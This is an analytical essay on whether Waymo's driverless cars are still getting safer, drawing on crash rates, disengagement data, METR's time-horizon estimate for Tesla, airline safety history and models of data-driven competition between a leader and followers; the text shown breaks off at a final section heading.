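Waymo's reported reduction in serious-injury crashes relative to human drivers rose from 92% to 95%. The implied number of crashes stayed at three in each release, while the number expected from human drivers rose from 38 to 50 and then 58. At its earlier rate, the fleet would have had about 1.8 more such crashes over the extra distance, with a 17% chance of having none. Luck could therefore explain the whole improvement. Late police reports could also explain it, because Waymo uses them to count these crashes and is most likely to be missing the newest ones.

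Waymo's site explains statistical significance using an example that could mislead anyone looking for a trend, with 34 airbag crashes over 71.1 million miles, a 71% reduction. The 79% reduction at 96 million miles implies about 33 airbag crashes in total, which would mean the fleet had none in the 25 million miles in between. The example may combine a crash count from one release with the mileage from another.

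### The rate in each new stretch of driving

Cumulative figures change slowly because they include the old miles. If Waymo's injury-crash rate had halved on 1 January 2026, the reduction in the June release would have been 85% instead of 82%. Subtracting each release's totals from the next release's gives a rate for the new miles alone.

| Period | Miles | Injury crashes | Per million miles | Human benchmark for the same miles | Reduction |
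|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to December 2025 | 170.7 million | 122 | 0.71 (0.59–0.85) | 3.90 | 82% |
| January to March 2026 | 49.9 million | 34 | 0.68 (0.47–0.95) | 3.95 | 83% |
| April to June 2026 | 50.7 million | 27 | 0.53 (0.35–0.77) | 3.18 | 83% |

Waymo's rate fell in both quarters, but chance could easily explain the difference between 34 crashes in one quarter and 27 in the next. The rate of airbag crashes was 0.28 per million miles up to December, rose to 0.36 in the first quarter, and returned to 0.28 in the second. The subtraction is also slightly inaccurate, because the first quarter includes Atlanta's earlier miles and any correction to old data shows up in the newest quarter.

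These counts are enough for a rough estimate of the growth exponent. Under the power law, total crashes grow in proportion to *E*^(1−*a*), so

*a* = 1 − ln(183/122) / ln(271.3/170.7) ≈ 0.12

The 95% interval runs from about −0.1 to 0.35. It includes zero, which would mean no improvement, and barely reaches the range that NIST considers typical. At 0.12, cutting the crash rate by another factor of ten would take roughly a hundred million times the exposure, which no fleet will drive. Either Waymo's software has nearly stopped getting safer or injury crashes are a poor measure of its progress.

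### Has expansion hidden the improvement?

A fleet's overall rate can stay flat while its software improves if the fleet is moving into places where driving is harder. If this happened at Waymo, the rate should have fallen within each city.

| City | Injury crashes per million miles up to December 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 0.77 | 0.48 |
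| Los Angeles | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Austin | 0.65 | 0.39 |

Waymo's injury crash rate fell in all four cities. If the rate in each city had stayed the same, Waymo would have had about 69 injury crashes across the four in the first half of 2026, but it had 54. This is encouraging, though a gap of this size could still be chance. Expansion hid a little of the decline, because Los Angeles, where Waymo's rate is highest, accounted for a growing share of the miles. That shift alone would have raised the four-city average by about 5%.

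Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, so freeways can't explain the flat figure, and the series doesn't measure whether the cars are getting better at freeway driving, where Waymo had a lot of trouble in 2026.

### Changes in the benchmark

For the miles driven in the first half of 2026, Waymo's rate was 15% lower than before, and the human benchmark was 9% lower. So more than half of Waymo's improvement could be due to driving on safer streets.

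Most of the change in the benchmark came from the Bay Area, where Waymo's figure for the human rate fell from 7.47 injury crashes per million miles in the December data to 6.71 by June. To produce that drop, the benchmark for the 2026 miles alone must have been about 5.3. Waymo weights the benchmark by where its cars drive, so the fleet may have spread into quieter suburbs. Waymo may also have revised the human data, which would affect the calculation in the same way.

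Earlier changes in method make longer comparisons unreliable. In October 2024, Waymo began reading crash narratives for injuries of unknown severity, which could only add to its own count, and introduced the weighting by location (Waymo, 2025). The rise from 73% to 82% spans both changes, so it doesn't measure how much the software improved.

Waymo has also dropped some comparisons. It removed police-reported crashes from the hub in June 2025 because California's records omit many crashes that only damage property. That September it announced that it would stop publishing the comparison that counted crashes of every severity, because a new federal rule had exempted some crashes with less than $1,000 of damage and no injuries from reporting, and no data on human drivers had the same cut-off. The remaining measures are more trustworthy, but minor crashes were the most frequent and would have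 shown a trend soonest.

### Crashes that other drivers cause

Waymo's software can do little to prevent another driver from hitting the back of a stopped robotaxi. The next table separates out front-to-rear crashes and secondary crashes, which result from an earlier collision.

| Type of injury crash | Up to December 2025 | Per million miles | January to June 2026 | Per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
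| Front-to-rear | 57 | 0.33 | 31 | 0.31 |
| Secondary | 11 | 0.06 | 12 | 0.12 |
| All others | 54 | 0.32 | 18 | 0.18 |

Waymo's crash rate for the first two types together hardly changed, while its rate for all other types fell by 43%. If the underlying rate had stayed the same, chance would produce a fall that large about one time in 40. But crash data can be divided in many ways, and some of them will show a large fall by luck, so this is weaker evidence than it sounds. The benchmark for these other crashes also fell, but only by about 13%.

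For the other crashes, the growth exponent is about 0.4 (interval 0.1 to 0.7), which is typical of an industrial improvement programme. At 0.4, a further tenfold reduction in the crash rate would take about 300 times the exposure.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared the mix of crash types for driverless and human-driven vehicles from 2021 to 2024, which requires no mileage data. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless vehicles were struck about eight times as often as they struck another vehicle, while human-driven vehicles strike and are struck equally often.

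Applied to Waymo's figures, this gives a surprising result. Human drivers would have been in 169 front-to-rear injury crashes over the 271.3 million miles, about 85 times as the striking vehicle and 85 times as the struck one. Waymo was in 88. With Jang's ratio, it struck another vehicle about 9 times and another vehicle struck it about 79 times. Waymo's cars have nearly stopped running into people from behind, but people run into them about as often as they run into each other. (The ratio comes from several companies' cars in earlier years, so the split is approximate.)

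Front-to-rear and secondary crashes limit how far Waymo's headline reduction in injury crashes can rise. Gaining a full nine in all the other crash types, meaning a tenfold reduction, would raise the figure only from 82% to 88%. Eliminating those other types entirely would raise it to 89%.

Crashes caused by others are the main reason the figure stayed flat. Safer streets explain some of it, and new cities explain little. The software has probably continued to improve, but 18 crashes are too few to measure how fast.

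### How well the figures hold up

Waymo produces the series itself, so outside checks matter. In 2024 researchers led by the reinsurer Swiss Re compared insurance claims against Waymo over 3.8 million miles with claims against human drivers from the same zip codes. Waymo had 76% fewer property-damage claims and no bodily-injury claims. A follow-up over 25.3 million miles, which Jang's pricing study summarises, found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims. Liability claims mostly involve crashes for which the insured party may have to pay, so they leave out many collisions that other drivers cause, which may be why the reductions are larger than in Waymo's own series. Some of the researchers work for Waymo, so these studies are only partly independent.

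Zachary Shahan suggests in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* that Waymo should compare itself with new cars that have modern driver assistance. The second insurance study did this with models from 2018 to 2021, and Waymo still had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer bodily-injury claims than they did. The newer cars had roughly 20% fewer bodily-injury claims than the average car, so most of Waymo's advantage remains.

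In 2026, Teoh and colleagues at IIHS found that Waymo's rate of crashes serious enough for a police report was 68% lower in driverless operation than that of human drivers in the same areas and years. This is the most independent of these estimates. It is also the smallest reduction, partly because it includes milder crashes, except for Waymo's own figures for police-reported crashes, which showed reductions of 55% over the first 7.1 million miles and 48% at 22 million.

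Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, found that Waymo had about 14 crashes of any severity per million driverless miles in San Francisco, while Cruise had about 60. Cruise had driven only about 750,000 driverless miles there, but it had about 45 crashes, far too many for chance to explain the difference. Both companies were testing in the city at about the same time, so the general state of the technology was a poor guide to either one's failure rate.

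Two features of the injury data favour Waymo. First, its cars are often empty. Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes involved a vehicle with nobody inside. In a sample of 167 of the more serious crashes, someone was hurt in 28% of all the crashes but in 44% of those with a passenger on board. If Waymo's cars always carried someone, and injuries rose in that proportion, the 82% reduction would become about 72%. Second, the data are adjusted for human crashes that are not reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be about 74%, and without either advantage it would be about 59%.

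That is probably too pessimistic. Human drivers leave many injury crashes unreported, and not having a driver to injure is a real benefit of a driverless car. Waymo points out that its airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside. Crashes that set off an airbag are also 82% below the benchmark, with no adjustment for unreported crashes.

Streetsblog NYC (2026) objects that there is no evidence of a citywide benefit. This is true, but Waymo's fleet is still too small for one to be detectable. The fleet now drives about 200 million miles a year, while the human benchmark in Waymo's example for statistical significance covers 17.8 billion miles. If the benchmark represents one year of driving, replacing 1.1% of it with cars that have 82% fewer injury crashes would cut total injury crashes by about 0.9%, which is too little to distinguish from normal year-to-year variation.

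Streetsblog NYC's other complaints, that the cars pass school buses illegally and pull into bike lanes to pick people up, are harder to dismiss. Neither behavior affects Waymo's crash rate unless someone gets hurt, so a fleet could improve on every measure in the series while its traffic violations got worse. According to Quartz (2026), analysts also object that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped, so the series measures improvement on a set of roads that Waymo chooses and can change.

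### Disengagements

Before robotaxi companies had many driverless miles, the usual measure of progress was the distance between disengagements in California. Waymo's rose from about 5,600 miles in 2017 to 11,000 in 2018 and 30,000 in 2020. The disengagement rate halved every 15 months, which would add a nine of reliability about every four years.

In 2021 the distance between disengagements fell to about 8,000 miles. If the series ends there, the halving time is nearly eight years instead of 15 months. The 2020 figure rests on 21 disengagements, so the underlying distance that year could have been anywhere from about 20,000 to 48,000 miles. Even the low end is far above 8,000, so chance alone does not explain the drop. What Waymo was testing, and how readily its safety drivers intervened, must also have changed, because the software almost certainly did not become four times worse in a year.

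Nuro, which began with small delivery vehicles, had a similar reversal. Its distance between disengagements fell from 2,044 miles in 2024 to 646 in 2025, while it was moving from delivery to software for other companies' cars, including a planned robotaxi for Uber. A company that takes on harder work can look worse by this measure even if its software is improving.

The California DMV has warned against using the reports to compare companies, whose test roads and safety drivers differ. Comparing one company's results over several years has the same problem. The results can even get worse as the cars improve, because once the cars can drive themselves on easier streets, the company's safety drivers spend more of their time on difficult streets and new software.

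News reports are an even weaker basis for measuring a trend. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, collected 75 incidents involving autonomous vehicles from media accounts over 128 months and compared them with the miles driven in California. More than half the months had no incidents, and reports arrived an average of 170 days after the event. The researchers tried statistical models that sorted the months into phases such as rapid expansion and successful control, but concluded that the models could not do this reliably without experts to interpret the results.

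### Tesla's pace

The best-known estimate of Tesla's progress comes from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. For several fields, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimates the length of task that AI can complete in half of its attempts. For Tesla's driver-assistance software, this time horizon doubled about every 20 months.

METR used data from Tesla FSD Tracker, a website that combines surveys with records from two apps that owners use to log their drives. METR left out software versions with few miles and gave city and highway driving equal weight. It converted distance into time by assuming speeds of 30 mph in cities and 60 mph on highways, and it counted an hour without a disengagement as success at an hour-long task.

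At a constant disengagement rate, with an average of *M* minutes between disengagements, the chance of driving *t* minutes without one is one half when

*t* = *M* × ln 2 ≈ 0.69 *M*

Doubling the time horizon therefore means halving the disengagement rate. Adding a nine of reliability, a tenfold reduction in the failure rate, takes 3.3 doublings, or about five and a half years at METR's pace. Karpathy recalled Tesla adding a nine every 20 to 30 months, which implies a doubling every six to nine months, two to three times faster than METR's estimate. The two estimates cover different years and probably different kinds of failure, and early gains may have been easier.

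The other fields METR examined improved much faster, with time horizons in software, mathematics and science questions doubling every two to six months. Part of the difference may be that METR's data for these fields come from benchmarks, which it thinks are easier than real work and easier to improve on through training. Driving was the only field in which people were using the system for a real job.

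A time horizon based on 50% success is also a poor measure of safety. A car with a time horizon of ten hours can drive for only about nine minutes with a 99% chance of needing no help. METR acknowledges that owners may use the software mainly where they already trust it, and the data do not show whether a driver took over because of a dangerous mistake or out of impatience. METR thinks Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla but could not include it, because Waymo does not publish the necessary figures.

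Crash data from Tesla's robotaxis are even more limited. The service in Austin began with a Tesla employee in each car. Electrek, a news site about electric vehicles, counted 14 reported crashes, mostly minor, by mid-January 2026 and estimated that the cars had driven about 800,000 miles. That is 17.5 crashes per million miles, with a 95% interval from 10 to 29. In Jang's pricing study, Waymo's rate for crashes of every severity in Austin was 10.15, just inside that interval. Tesla's rate was probably higher, even with someone supervising, but 14 crashes are too few to be sure.

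By September 2026, Tesla claimed to have driven one million miles with no supervisor in the car. If all of these miles were in Austin, human drivers would be expected to have about 3.3 injury crashes over the same distance, with a 4% chance of having none. A record with no injury crashes would therefore be just enough to show that Tesla's cars have fewer of them than human drivers do, but a record with even one would not.

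The same million miles, which Waymo's fleet drives in less than two days, are too few to show whether Tesla has caught up with Waymo. A fleet with Waymo's Austin rate of 0.52 injury crashes per million miles would have a 59% chance of having none over that distance, and a fleet with a considerably higher rate could also have none by chance. Tesla would need to drive about 5.8 million miles without an injury crash to show that its rate was below Waymo's. Even human drivers in Austin would have an 84% chance of driving a million miles without a serious-injury crash.

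### Fifty years of airline safety

Airlines have by far the longest record of late improvement. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, has spent decades tracking the risk of dying on a commercial flight. *Airline Safety* (Barnett and Reig Torres, 2024) gives the number of passenger boardings worldwide for each passenger killed.

| Period | Boardings per death | Improvement on the previous period |
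|---|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 | |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 | 2.1 times |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million | 1.7 times |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million | 2.1 times |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million | 2.9 times |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million | 1.7 times |

The risk of death per boarding has fallen by about 7% a year, halving about every nine years. The decline shows no sign of levelling off, although the series ends in 2022. Deaths on airliners come in clusters, so only averages over several years mean much. At the latest rate, about 5 billion boardings a year would result in about 365 deaths, and the Air India crash in June 2025 alone killed 241 people on board, about two thirds of that number.

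| Measure | Period | Time to halve | Time to gain a nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's disengagements per mile | 2017 to 2020 | 15 months | 4 years |
| Waymo's disengagements per mile | 2017 to 2021 | 8 years | 26 years |
| Tesla's disengagements per mile, from METR's estimate | up to 2025 | 20 months | 5.5 years |
| Deaths per airline boarding | 1968–1977 to 2018–2022 | 9 years | 30 years |

Airlines have improved more slowly than self-driving cars, but their record is measured in deaths, which are far rarer than disengagements, and flying was already fairly safe in the 1970s. The aviation record is more useful as evidence that a mature industry can keep becoming more reliable for half a century, at a pace too slow to notice from one year to the next.

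Improvement can also speed up when an industry works together on safety. In 1998 American airlines, manufacturers and regulators formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which studied past accidents and agreed on the most valuable changes. The team aimed to cut the risk of death on US airlines by 80% in ten years and reported a cut of 83%. At that pace, reliability would gain a nine, meaning a tenfold cut in risk, every 13 years. Some of the improvement would have happened anyway, since airlines were already adopting equipment such as terrain warning systems.

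Several causes of the airlines' progress have counterparts in driving. One is that airlines train pilots to follow the same procedures and checklists, so safety depends less on who is flying. A driverless fleet gets this consistency almost automatically because every car runs the same software. It has therefore already made a gain that took airlines decades, but its cars also share the same faults.

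The lack of shared incident reports is a bigger gap. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes confidentially to a system that NASA runs, so other airlines can learn from an error before it kills anyone. Driverless car companies must report crashes to NHTSA, but they have no similar system for near misses, so if a Waymo almost hits a firefighter, Zoox's engineers will probably never hear about it.

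The narratives in companies' crash reports leave things out. Jang used a language model to read them and found that 18% of the narratives for crashes with an inflated airbag never mentioned it, although the company had recorded it elsewhere on the form. The model's answers also tended to match the company's version of events. It identified only 7 of the 26 crashes in which the recorded points of contact showed that the driverless vehicle had struck the other one. Airline accident reports are more useful partly because independent investigators write them.

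Of these aviation practices, certification has the least developed counterpart in driving. Regulators approve an airliner's design before it carries passengers and review later changes that affect safety. The United States has no equivalent federal approval for driving software. Copying the aviation system would make each version's record longer and easier to interpret, because companies would change their software less often. But it could also delay fixes that are needed within weeks, such as one to keep a Waymo from driving past stopped school buses.

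## When slow late gains protect a leader and when they help a follower

Waymo had driven 271 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026, and Tesla claimed one million in September. If late gains in reliability are slow, Waymo's extra miles have given it only a modest advantage in safety, which helps Tesla. But slow gains also mean that a follower needs a very large number of miles before its cars are safe enough to run without a driver. Which effect matters more depends largely on whether customers and regulators only require a minimum level of safety or keep rewarding improvement beyond it.

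### A lead of 270 million miles

Suppose a leader has driven 271 million miles and a follower has driven 1 million. Each had a failure rate of 10 per million miles at the end of its first million, and both improve along the same power law with growth exponent *a*. The follower's failure rate is then 271^*a* times the leader's. Suppose also that regulators allow a driverless service only if it has at most 1 failure per million miles. The mileages resemble Waymo's and Tesla's, but the failure rates and threshold are made up.

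| Growth exponent *a* | Leader's failures per million miles | Follower's rate relative to the leader's | Total miles needed to reach the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 271 times | 10 million |
| 0.6 | 0.35 | 29 times | 46 million |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 16.5 times | 100 million |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 5.4 times | 2.2 billion |

A lower exponent narrows the gap between the companies but lengthens the follower's wait. With a test fleet that drives 10 million miles a year, the follower would reach the threshold in under a year at an exponent of 1, ten years at 0.5 and 215 years at 0.3.

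At an exponent of 0.3, however, the leader has not reached the threshold either. Slow gains protect the leader most when they are just fast enough for it to have reached the threshold. Here that exponent is about 0.41, and reaching the threshold takes 271 million miles. The follower still has 270 million miles to drive when the leader opens its service.

The gap narrows only if the follower's total mileage grows by a larger percentage than the leader's. If both totals double every year, the follower's failure rate stays 16.5 times the leader's at an exponent of 0.5. If both companies drive 200 million miles in the next year, their totals become 471 million and 201 million, and the ratio drops to 1.5. A follower with a fleet as large as the leader's could therefore catch up quickly, but it can't collect fares to pay for that fleet until it passes the threshold.

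Waymo's record doesn't settle which exponent to use. Its injury crashes gave an exponent of about 0.12, which would make the follower's rate only twice the leader's. Leaving out the types of crash that other drivers mostly cause gave about 0.4, which would make the follower's rate nine times the leader's.

### What another nine is worth

The value of a driving system rises very unevenly as it improves. In *Is knowledge power?*, the economists Hagiu and Wright use the example of Mobileye's driver-assistance systems. A moderate amount of driving might be enough to reach 90% accuracy, and reaching 99% would take a lot more. But rare situations can kill people, so much of the economic value may come only when accuracy is close enough to 100% for companies to deploy the technology widely.

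Further gains may then matter much less to riders. Suppose a rider would pay $1 to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of a crash that seriously injures or kills someone. A five-mile trip carries about that chance at the human benchmark, and about a one-in-18-million chance at the rate implied by Waymo's figures. Switching from an average human driver to a Waymo is worth about $1 to this rider, and a further tenfold cut in risk would be worth about 5 cents. A rival that arrived five minutes sooner or charged a dollar less would probably win the trip, even if its serious-crash rate were ten times Waymo's.

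Riders also can't learn from their own experience which service is safer. A rider taking two such trips a day would go about 25,000 years between serious crashes at Waymo's rate. News of a single crash may affect riders' choices far more than any difference in crash rates.

Insurers have more reason to reward small differences, because they pay the claims. If an injury crash costs $100,000 on average and a fleet has one such crash per million miles, its claims cost 10 cents a mile. Halving the rate saves 5 cents a mile, or $10 million a year for a fleet that drives 200 million miles, but only $100,000 for one that drives 2 million. The larger fleet can afford to spend a hundred times as much on the same improvement. So where insurance costs matter, a leader has more data and a stronger reason to keep improving.

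Regulators can keep a minimum safety standard fixed or raise it over time. NHTSA appears to favour a fixed minimum. According to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026), the agency plans to define "behavioral competencies" for driverless cars and tests to measure them. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, wants a manufacturer to know "with certainty" whether its vehicle meets the requirements. A follower that passed such tests would have the same legal permission as Waymo, even if Waymo passed by a much wider margin.

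A company's cars can also be safe enough for some roads but not for others. CNA's *Waymo pauses robotaxi rides on US freeways after California ban* (2026) calls the November suspension a setback to Waymo's rapid expansion in the United States and abroad. A rival with a worse record on city streets could then win airport trips if its own cars were safe enough for freeways.

### A model of learning from customers

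A company whose product improves with use may attract more customers, who then supply more data. *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2020) examines how well this protects a company by modelling an incumbent and an entrant with the same costs that compete on price over infinitely many rounds. In each round, all customers buy from the firm that offers the better deal, so that firm also gets all the new data.

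The incumbent's product is worth a basic value plus *f*(*N*), the value added by *N* past rounds of sales. The entrant's product is worth its own basic value plus *g*(*M*). In the main version, learning eventually reaches a ceiling, and everyone knows the products' values and the shape of both learning curves. A firm may sell below cost to win a round, because the data will make its product more valuable later.

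The entrant wins if its basic product is better than the incumbent's by at least

Δ = (1 − δ) × Σ δ^*j* × [*f*(*N* + *j*) − *g*(*M* + *j*)]

where the sum runs over *j* = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the value today of a dollar in the next round. Δ is a weighted average of the incumbent's learning advantage now and in future rounds, assuming that each firm wins every round from now on.

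Suppose each round of learning adds $1 to the value of a trip, up to a ceiling of $10. The incumbent has had eight rounds and the entrant two, so the incumbent's learning is worth $6 more. With δ = 0.9, Δ is only $2.58, because the incumbent will soon have nothing left to learn, while the entrant can keep improving and so is willing to offer a large discount now. If the ceiling were $100, Δ would be about $6. A leader's data protects it much better when there is still a lot left to learn.

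An entrant can win even with less data and a basic product no better than the incumbent's, if it will eventually learn more than the incumbent and both firms care enough about the future. In driving, such an entrant might be a company whose algorithm learns more from each mile.

Hagiu and Wright also considered S-shaped learning, in which data adds no value until a firm has a minimum amount. This case is closer to driving. If neither firm has reached the minimum, a technical advance that brings both closer to it helps the incumbent, because its lead becomes valuable sooner. If both have passed the minimum, an advance that brings both closer to the ceiling helps the entrant, because the incumbent has less time to profit from its lead.

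That result does not cover a market in which the leader has passed the minimum and the follower has not, which is roughly the situation in driving. Under the same formula, moving both firms forward can then help either one. Suppose the minimum is five rounds, the ceiling is ten and each round in between adds $1. If the incumbent has had five rounds and the entrant one, moving both forward by a round raises Δ from $1.27 to $1.41, which helps the incumbent. If the incumbent has had eight and the entrant two, moving both forward by a round lowers Δ from $2.02 to $1.91, which helps the entrant. Better AI for everyone could therefore strengthen or weaken Waymo's position, depending on how much Waymo still has to gain.

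The model also assumes that an entrant can always win customers, and their data, by cutting its price. A follower without a permit can't sell driverless rides at any price, so to get data it has to pay for test miles or sell something else, as Tesla does with its supervised cars. The winner in the model also serves everyone, whereas a robotaxi company can serve only as many people as its cars can carry. This limit probably helps followers, because a second company with a permit can pick up riders when the leader's cars are busy.

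In the model, requiring the leader to share its data with followers never reduces the combined benefit to firms and customers, but it can leave customers worse off. An entrant that expects to receive the leader's data has less reason to sell cheaply to collect its own, which lets the incumbent charge more too. This objection is weaker in driving while the follower has no permit, because it puts no pressure on prices then anyway. A shared system for reporting near misses, like the one airlines have, would probably do riders more good than harm.

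### How much data is enough?

The technology analyst Benedict Evans, in *Winner-takes-all effects in autonomous cars*, asked a similar question when Waymo was driving only about 25,000 miles a week. He expected sensors to become commodities, so any lasting advantage would come from maps and driving data. A company with 500,000 autonomous cars would update its maps more often than one with 10,000, so its cars would encounter fewer surprises. Its recordings of real traffic would also make its simulations more accurate.

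Evans suspected that this advantage had a limit. If a car can drive in Naples for a year without getting confused, he wrote, "how much more is there to improve?" If several companies could reach that point, carmakers would buy self-driving systems from five or ten suppliers, much as they buy anti-lock brakes. If Waymo alone could, it might dominate the industry as Google's Android dominates phones. He also thought that smaller carmakers might pool their maps, and that advances in machine learning might greatly reduce the data needed.

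The Naples test is a better measure of convenience than of safety. Waymo's cars average roughly 50,000 miles a year each. If one car drove that far without getting confused, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that it gets confused less than once every 17,000 miles. Human drivers on Waymo's streets go 265,000 miles between injury crashes, so a car could seem finished to its passengers long before anyone knew whether it was safe.

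In 2018, Evans asked in *Is Tesla disruptive?* whether enough data meant 100 or 1,000 cars driving for a year, or a million. Waymo's record gives a partial answer. After 7.1 million driverless miles, or about 140 cars driving for a year at today's pace, Waymo already had 80% fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark, though it had also logged many supervised and simulated miles by then. At 271 million driverless miles, or about 5,400 car-years, its cars were still entering closed freeway lanes. Several companies may therefore be able to collect enough data for city streets, while freeways require more data, different data or better software.

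### Whether a follower can do without the leader's data

Even if a company needs a lot of data, it may not need the leader's. MIT IDE's *Can Big Data Protect a Firm from Competition?* (2016) describes a test that Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker applied to data. Under this test, data give a company a lasting advantage only if they are valuable, rare, hard to imitate and hard to replace. Lambrecht and Tucker (2017) add that one company's use of data does not leave less for others, and that data cost almost nothing to reproduce.

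Records of driverless miles are valuable, and they are rare because few companies have permits and large fleets. A follower can't copy a leader's records from the outside. The hardest question is whether it can replace them with simulation, supervised miles or models trained on other data.

Customers of the Dragon dictation program used to train it on their own voices, which made it more accurate the longer they used it. Hagiu and Wright explain that researchers then developed systems trained on existing databases, which needed little or no training on a new voice. This let many companies offer speech recognition without years of customer data.

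Their example of x.ai, a start-up whose software arranged meetings by email, suggests the opposite. Google had vast stores of emails and calendars, but x.ai's founder said it had no useful data, because none of those records showed people negotiating with an AI agent. Data from supervised driving may have a similar gap, because it does not show what happens after a car makes a mistake that a driver would have corrected, or how police and passengers deal with an empty driver's seat. Waymo calls improving a driver-assistance system until it can drive alone a "false summit".

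Norbäck and Persson (2023), in *Why Big Data Can Make Creative Destruction More Creative*, modelled a market where all firms have the same machine learning but only incumbents have historical data. In their model, big data raises the barriers to entry if newcomers have poor access to it. They disagree with Hagiu and Wright less than it seems, because in both papers the leader's protection depends on what a newcomer can learn without the leader's data. Evidence from real markets is scarce. ICLE, a law and economics think tank sceptical of treating data as a barrier to entry, says "actual economic studies of data network effects are few and far between".

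Data also protects a leader less if it goes out of date quickly. A recording of a dust storm may be useful for many years because dust storms are rare and don't change much. But a map of roadworks may be useless within a week, so a leader has to keep driving to maintain that advantage.

### What a follower doesn't have to learn again

A follower today can avoid some of the work the leader had to do. In the illustrative example, halving the follower's failure rate at every mileage would cut the distance to the threshold by a factor of 2^(1/*a*), so the reduction is greater when learning from miles is slower. At an exponent of 0.5, the distance falls from 100 million miles to 25 million. At 0.3, it falls from 2.2 billion to 214 million.

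This works only if the follower has also avoided rare faults. In the invented list of 1,440 fault types, the ten most common cause 100 of the 144 failures per million miles at the start. A follower that began without those ten would start at less than a third of that rate. But after a million miles its rate would be 24 per million, the same as if it had started with them, because a follower that started with them would have found and fixed them by then.

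Staff who change employers bring knowledge of both kinds of fault. An engineer who has spent years investigating failures knows which designs did not work and where to look for faults. The law limits what they may take to a new employer, and Waymo sued Uber over files it accused a departing engineer of taking.

Published research can save a follower from building systems it would later have to replace. Waymo used to have separate models for tasks such as detecting pedestrians and reading traffic lights, and says this became impossible to maintain at scale. It now uses fewer, larger models, and a newcomer can start with that approach. Waymo's scaling-law research also gives followers a starting point for balancing model size against data, but it doesn't give them the 447,000 hours of driving data the research used.

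Hardware is also getting cheaper. Evans expected the price of a lidar unit to fall from $50,000 to a few hundred dollars. Equipping 1,000 cars with one unit each would then cost less than $1 million instead of $50 million. Cheaper computation also makes it possible to train models that would have been too expensive in 2009.

General-purpose models might help most with rare situations. Waymo uses vision-language models, which interpret images and text together, to work out what a police officer's gestures mean. These models are too slow to control the car, so a faster system drives and uses their output as guidance. Waymo's were trained with Gemini, Google's AI model, but a rival could build on a similar model without having filmed thousands of officers. The rival would still have to make its car act correctly on what the model recognised, which Waymo's software failed to do in the hand-signal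 crash.

Axios reports that Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are relying even more heavily on large models, using single networks that turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands. Waymo says it tried purely end-to-end systems and found they did not meet its safety standard at its scale. A smaller follower may meet a fixed safety threshold sooner with such a system, but it would still have to show that its failures are rare enough for a large fleet.

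Followers can also study the leader's failures. Recall filings describe Waymo's trouble with school buses, floods and closed lanes, and any company can add these situations to its tests. CBS News' *Tesla and Waymo executives defend the safety of self-driving cars* reports that Waymo has been working with Austin's school district to collect data on different patterns of bus lights. A rival could ask the district for the same help.

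The direct benefit of knowing these faults is probably small, because so few become public. Suppose a follower learns of eight fault types that each occur once every 10 million miles. Fixing them in advance removes 0.8 of the 144 failures per million miles on the invented list. After 10 million miles, the advantage falls to about 0.3 of 7.4 failures per million miles, because the follower would have found most of the eight itself. The filings are more useful if each one leads the follower to a family of related faults, such as errors in handling the different ways crews close a road.

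### What makes entry more expensive

The leader's failures can also lead to rules that every later company has to meet. Claims Journal links NHTSA's planned requirements to incidents such as Waymo's driving into construction zones and past school buses. *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) reports on proposed federal standards to keep robotaxis from blocking emergency crews. Waymo improved its handling of these situations while it was already carrying passengers, but a follower may have to handle them correctly before it can start.

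Some requirements cost nearly the same for a fleet of any size. Suppose an emergency hotline needs five people on duty day and night at $30 an hour. That comes to $1.3 million a year, or about $26,000 per car for a fleet of 50 but only $330 per car for a fleet of 4,000. (A larger fleet would get more calls, so the real difference would be somewhat smaller.)

Regulation can also make it easier for followers to enter the market. NHTSA has proposed dropping its requirement for manual brake pedals in driverless vehicles, which would help Tesla introduce its Cybercab, and it may also drop the mirror requirement. A clear federal test could save followers from negotiating with many states that have different rules. Roughly half the states had laws on self-driving cars by February 2026.

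A follower must drive many more miles to prove its cars are safe if regulators compare it with the leader instead of with human drivers. It needs 14 million miles without a serious-injury crash to show with 95% confidence that its rate of such crashes is below the human benchmark, and about 271 million to show that the rate is below Waymo's. The leader's success could therefore make its rivals' evidence look inadequate, even if their cars are safer than human drivers.

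One company's failure can also stop others from expanding. On 31 March 2026, more than 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in the streets of Wuhan, stranding passengers. Baidu had to suspend its service there, and the authorities stopped issuing new permits to any company, according to The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. Its rivals Pony AI and WeRide could continue their existing services, but no company could add cars, start a new test project or enter another city. The authorities had resumed issuing permits by late July, after a suspension of several months (San Vicente, 2026, *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*).

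A freeze like this hurts followers because a company with hundreds of cars can keep learning from them, while one that planned to expand from ten cars to a hundred is stuck with ten. In this case, though, the leader also lost its Wuhan service.

Investors expected some of the damage to spread to Baidu's rivals. Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026) reports that Baidu's shares fell 3.9% and its rivals' shares fell by less. These falls are hard to compare because Baidu also has a large search business, so a 3.9% fall in its total value could represent a much larger share of what its robotaxis are worth.

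### When the leader proposes the standard

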